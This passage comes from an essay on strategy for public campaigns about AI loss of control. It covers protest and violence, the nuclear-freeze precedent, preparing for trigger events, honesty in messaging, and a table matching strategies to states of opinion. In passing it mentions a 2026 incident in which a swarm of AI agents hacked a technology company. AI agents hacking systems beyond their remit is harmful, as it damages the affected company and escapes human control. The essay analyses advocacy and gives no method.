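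Civil rights activists could show the country what they were protesting by sitting at a segregated lunch counter. Campaigners protesting about loss of control of AI have no equivalent, which makes it harder for them to get the sympathetic coverage that Wasow describes.

In experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and colleagues found that people supported a movement less after reading that its activists had blocked roads or damaged property. In later experiments, however, a radical group made a moderate group in the same movement more popular, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A moderate AI group might therefore gain from another group's disruptive protests, as long as the public can tell the two groups apart.

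The public may not make that distinction after serious violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction risk online and posted 34 messages in a public chat forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Many social media users cheered the attack, but people who comment on such news are a poor sample of the public.

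Careless language can also do harm. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called burning down AI labs a "proper reaction" to the race to build AI. He said he regretted the wording.

Transformer argues that organised politics makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something useful to do. It points out that the climate movement warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking the violence one might expect. The argument is reasonable, but one movement is not much evidence, and people who think AI could kill everyone within a few years may feel more desperate than people who fear a slower disaster.

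### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a mass movement about extinction. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York for disarmament. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nearly every state that had it on the ballot, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year.

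This history counts against the claim that extinction can't mobilise people. In a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war wasn't abstract, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The pictures probably mattered more than the memories, at least in the United States, where few people had lived in a bombed city. There are no equivalent pictures of loss of control, and the Hugging Face hack left nothing to photograph.

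The freeze also casts doubt on one explanation for small AI protests. According to Transformer, a conditional demand, such as asking each company to pause if all the others do, can rally only a limited number of people. But the freeze was conditional too, since it required both superpowers to stop. Forsberg's proposal was easy to explain, and most Americans already knew that the two countries had thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

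The Senate rejected the freeze, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. Many people who voted for a freeze in 1982 must have voted for him two years later, just as many opponents of data centres voted Republican in 2026. But in 1987, Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. Some historians think the peace movement made him more willing to negotiate and give it part of the credit, while others give most of the credit to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. If the first group is right, a movement can lose its main demand and still change what a government does.

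### Waiting for a trigger event

When Seismic published its report in July 2025, its chief executive, Sander Volten, compared the five groups to dry places in a forest and said that "one spark here" could "set the whole thing ablaze". Seismic predicted that a single scandal involving children, elections or relationships could cause a sharp swing in opinion and a surge of public engagement. It had no experiment or earlier event to support this prediction.

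The incidents of summer 2026 were a partial test. Polls so far show no large general turn against AI. But a swarm of agents hacking a technology company is further from daily life than the scandals Seismic had in mind. Polls of the whole public could also miss a surge within five small groups. July to October figures for membership, donations and letters to legislators would be better evidence.

The case for preparing holds even if opinion doesn't swing very far. Protest surged after Chernobyl in West Germany but not in the Netherlands, which suggests that an event helps campaigners most when they already have members and a decision to influence. They may have little time to act, since support for new nuclear plants had largely recovered within five months of the Three Mile Island accident. A group that starts drafting its bill after an accident will probably finish when most people have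 lost interest.

Preparation means having a bill that sponsors in both parties have agreed to introduce, a list of supporters in each legislator's district, and experts journalists already trust. None of this requires many people at first, so it suits campaigners who doubt they can hold the public's attention for years.

Waiting has its own risks. A serious loss of control might come without a smaller accident first, leaving no chance to use the plan. Legislators may also respond only to the accident they have just seen. After a hack, for example, they may demand better computer security and leave developers free to train more dangerous models. Opponents can prepare too, and some will be ready to blame a careless employee or a foreign government.

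Preparing for an event also can't replace organising, because a group with no members or money will struggle to survive until then. So campaigners would have to organise some concerned people now, then try to recruit many more when AI dominates the news.

### Whether to choose claims by their effect

All of this treats messages as tools for getting people to act. One objection is that campaigns should tell people the truth about AI as well as they can, rather than choose claims for their effect. The objection applies most directly to Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, because people think something is common if an example comes easily to mind. They consider such stories useful for raising salience "regardless of how common they may be". The stories may be true, but the method relies on people overestimating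 how often such events happen.

Every campaign has to leave some information out, but this becomes misleading when people would object if they learned the rest. Suppose a mother in Ohio signs a petition for safer chatbots for children. If the group behind it then tells her senator that she wants a halt to training larger models, it has misrepresented her. If the group had told her that it also worries about extinction, and explained why the same safety tests might help with both problems, she could have decided for herself whether to sign.

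Leaving extinction out altogether is also a problem for a group that considers it the greatest danger. Sherman can use his side roads honestly if he tells people where he thinks they lead. A campaigner who cares about jobs only as a way to get a pause is in a harder position, because workers might accept a deal that protects their jobs and lets development continue.

Some AI researchers worry that mass outreach will leave most people with mistaken beliefs that happen to make them cautious, such as the idea that today's chatbots hate humanity. Slower development might then rest on a misunderstanding. The argument from expert disagreement answers part of this worry, since people need to accept only that the experts disagree and that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A campaign that used this argument honestly would have to admit that many experts consider extinction unlikely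 and that a delay could hold back useful medicine.

Honesty may also have practical benefits. Hill and colleagues' explanation suggests that people keep an opinion longer if they weighed the argument when they heard it, so a fair account could have a more lasting effect than a frightening advert. And if an exaggerated claim turns out to be false, opponents can use it against the experts whose credibility Leicht wants to protect. But a campaign would still owe people the truth even if exaggerating won more signatures.

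Message testing can be compatible with this. Researchers could start with claims they believe are accurate and test which wording people understand best, including whether it gives them a realistic idea of how likely each danger is. The MaxDiff test measured which messages people found most compelling, so it can't show whether they understood them correctly.

### Which strategy fits which state of opinion

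The best strategy depends partly on which of the three positions on public opinion is right. Working with officials and experts is useful whichever is right, but it matters most if opinion leans towards controlling AI and few people base their vote on the issue, because the public would then accept legislation but put little pressure on legislators to pass it. The last column gives a result that should make campaigners reconsider.

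| State of opinion | Strategy it favours | Audience | Message | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Inform the broad public early and keep repeating the message | People with no firm view, such as some of the Europeans who give neutral or "don't know" answers | What experts agree and disagree about, and why uncertainty is a reason for care | In a panel survey, most people repeat their answers and hardly move after hearing a strong new argument |
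| Formed and negative | Organise concerned people now | People who already vote, petition or protest, including Seismic's five groups | One specific law, who is blocking it and what supporters can do this week | A change of wording or a short counter-argument reverses many answers, or supporters do nothing when acting is easy |
| Formed in direction but low in salience | Build organisations, agree proposals with officials in both parties, and act on a trigger event | Officials, experts and a core of members now, then the wider public in the weeks after an event | How the event happened and which prepared law would make another one less likely | A major event brings no rise in membership, donations or contact with legislators, or AI becomes a deciding issue for many voters without one |
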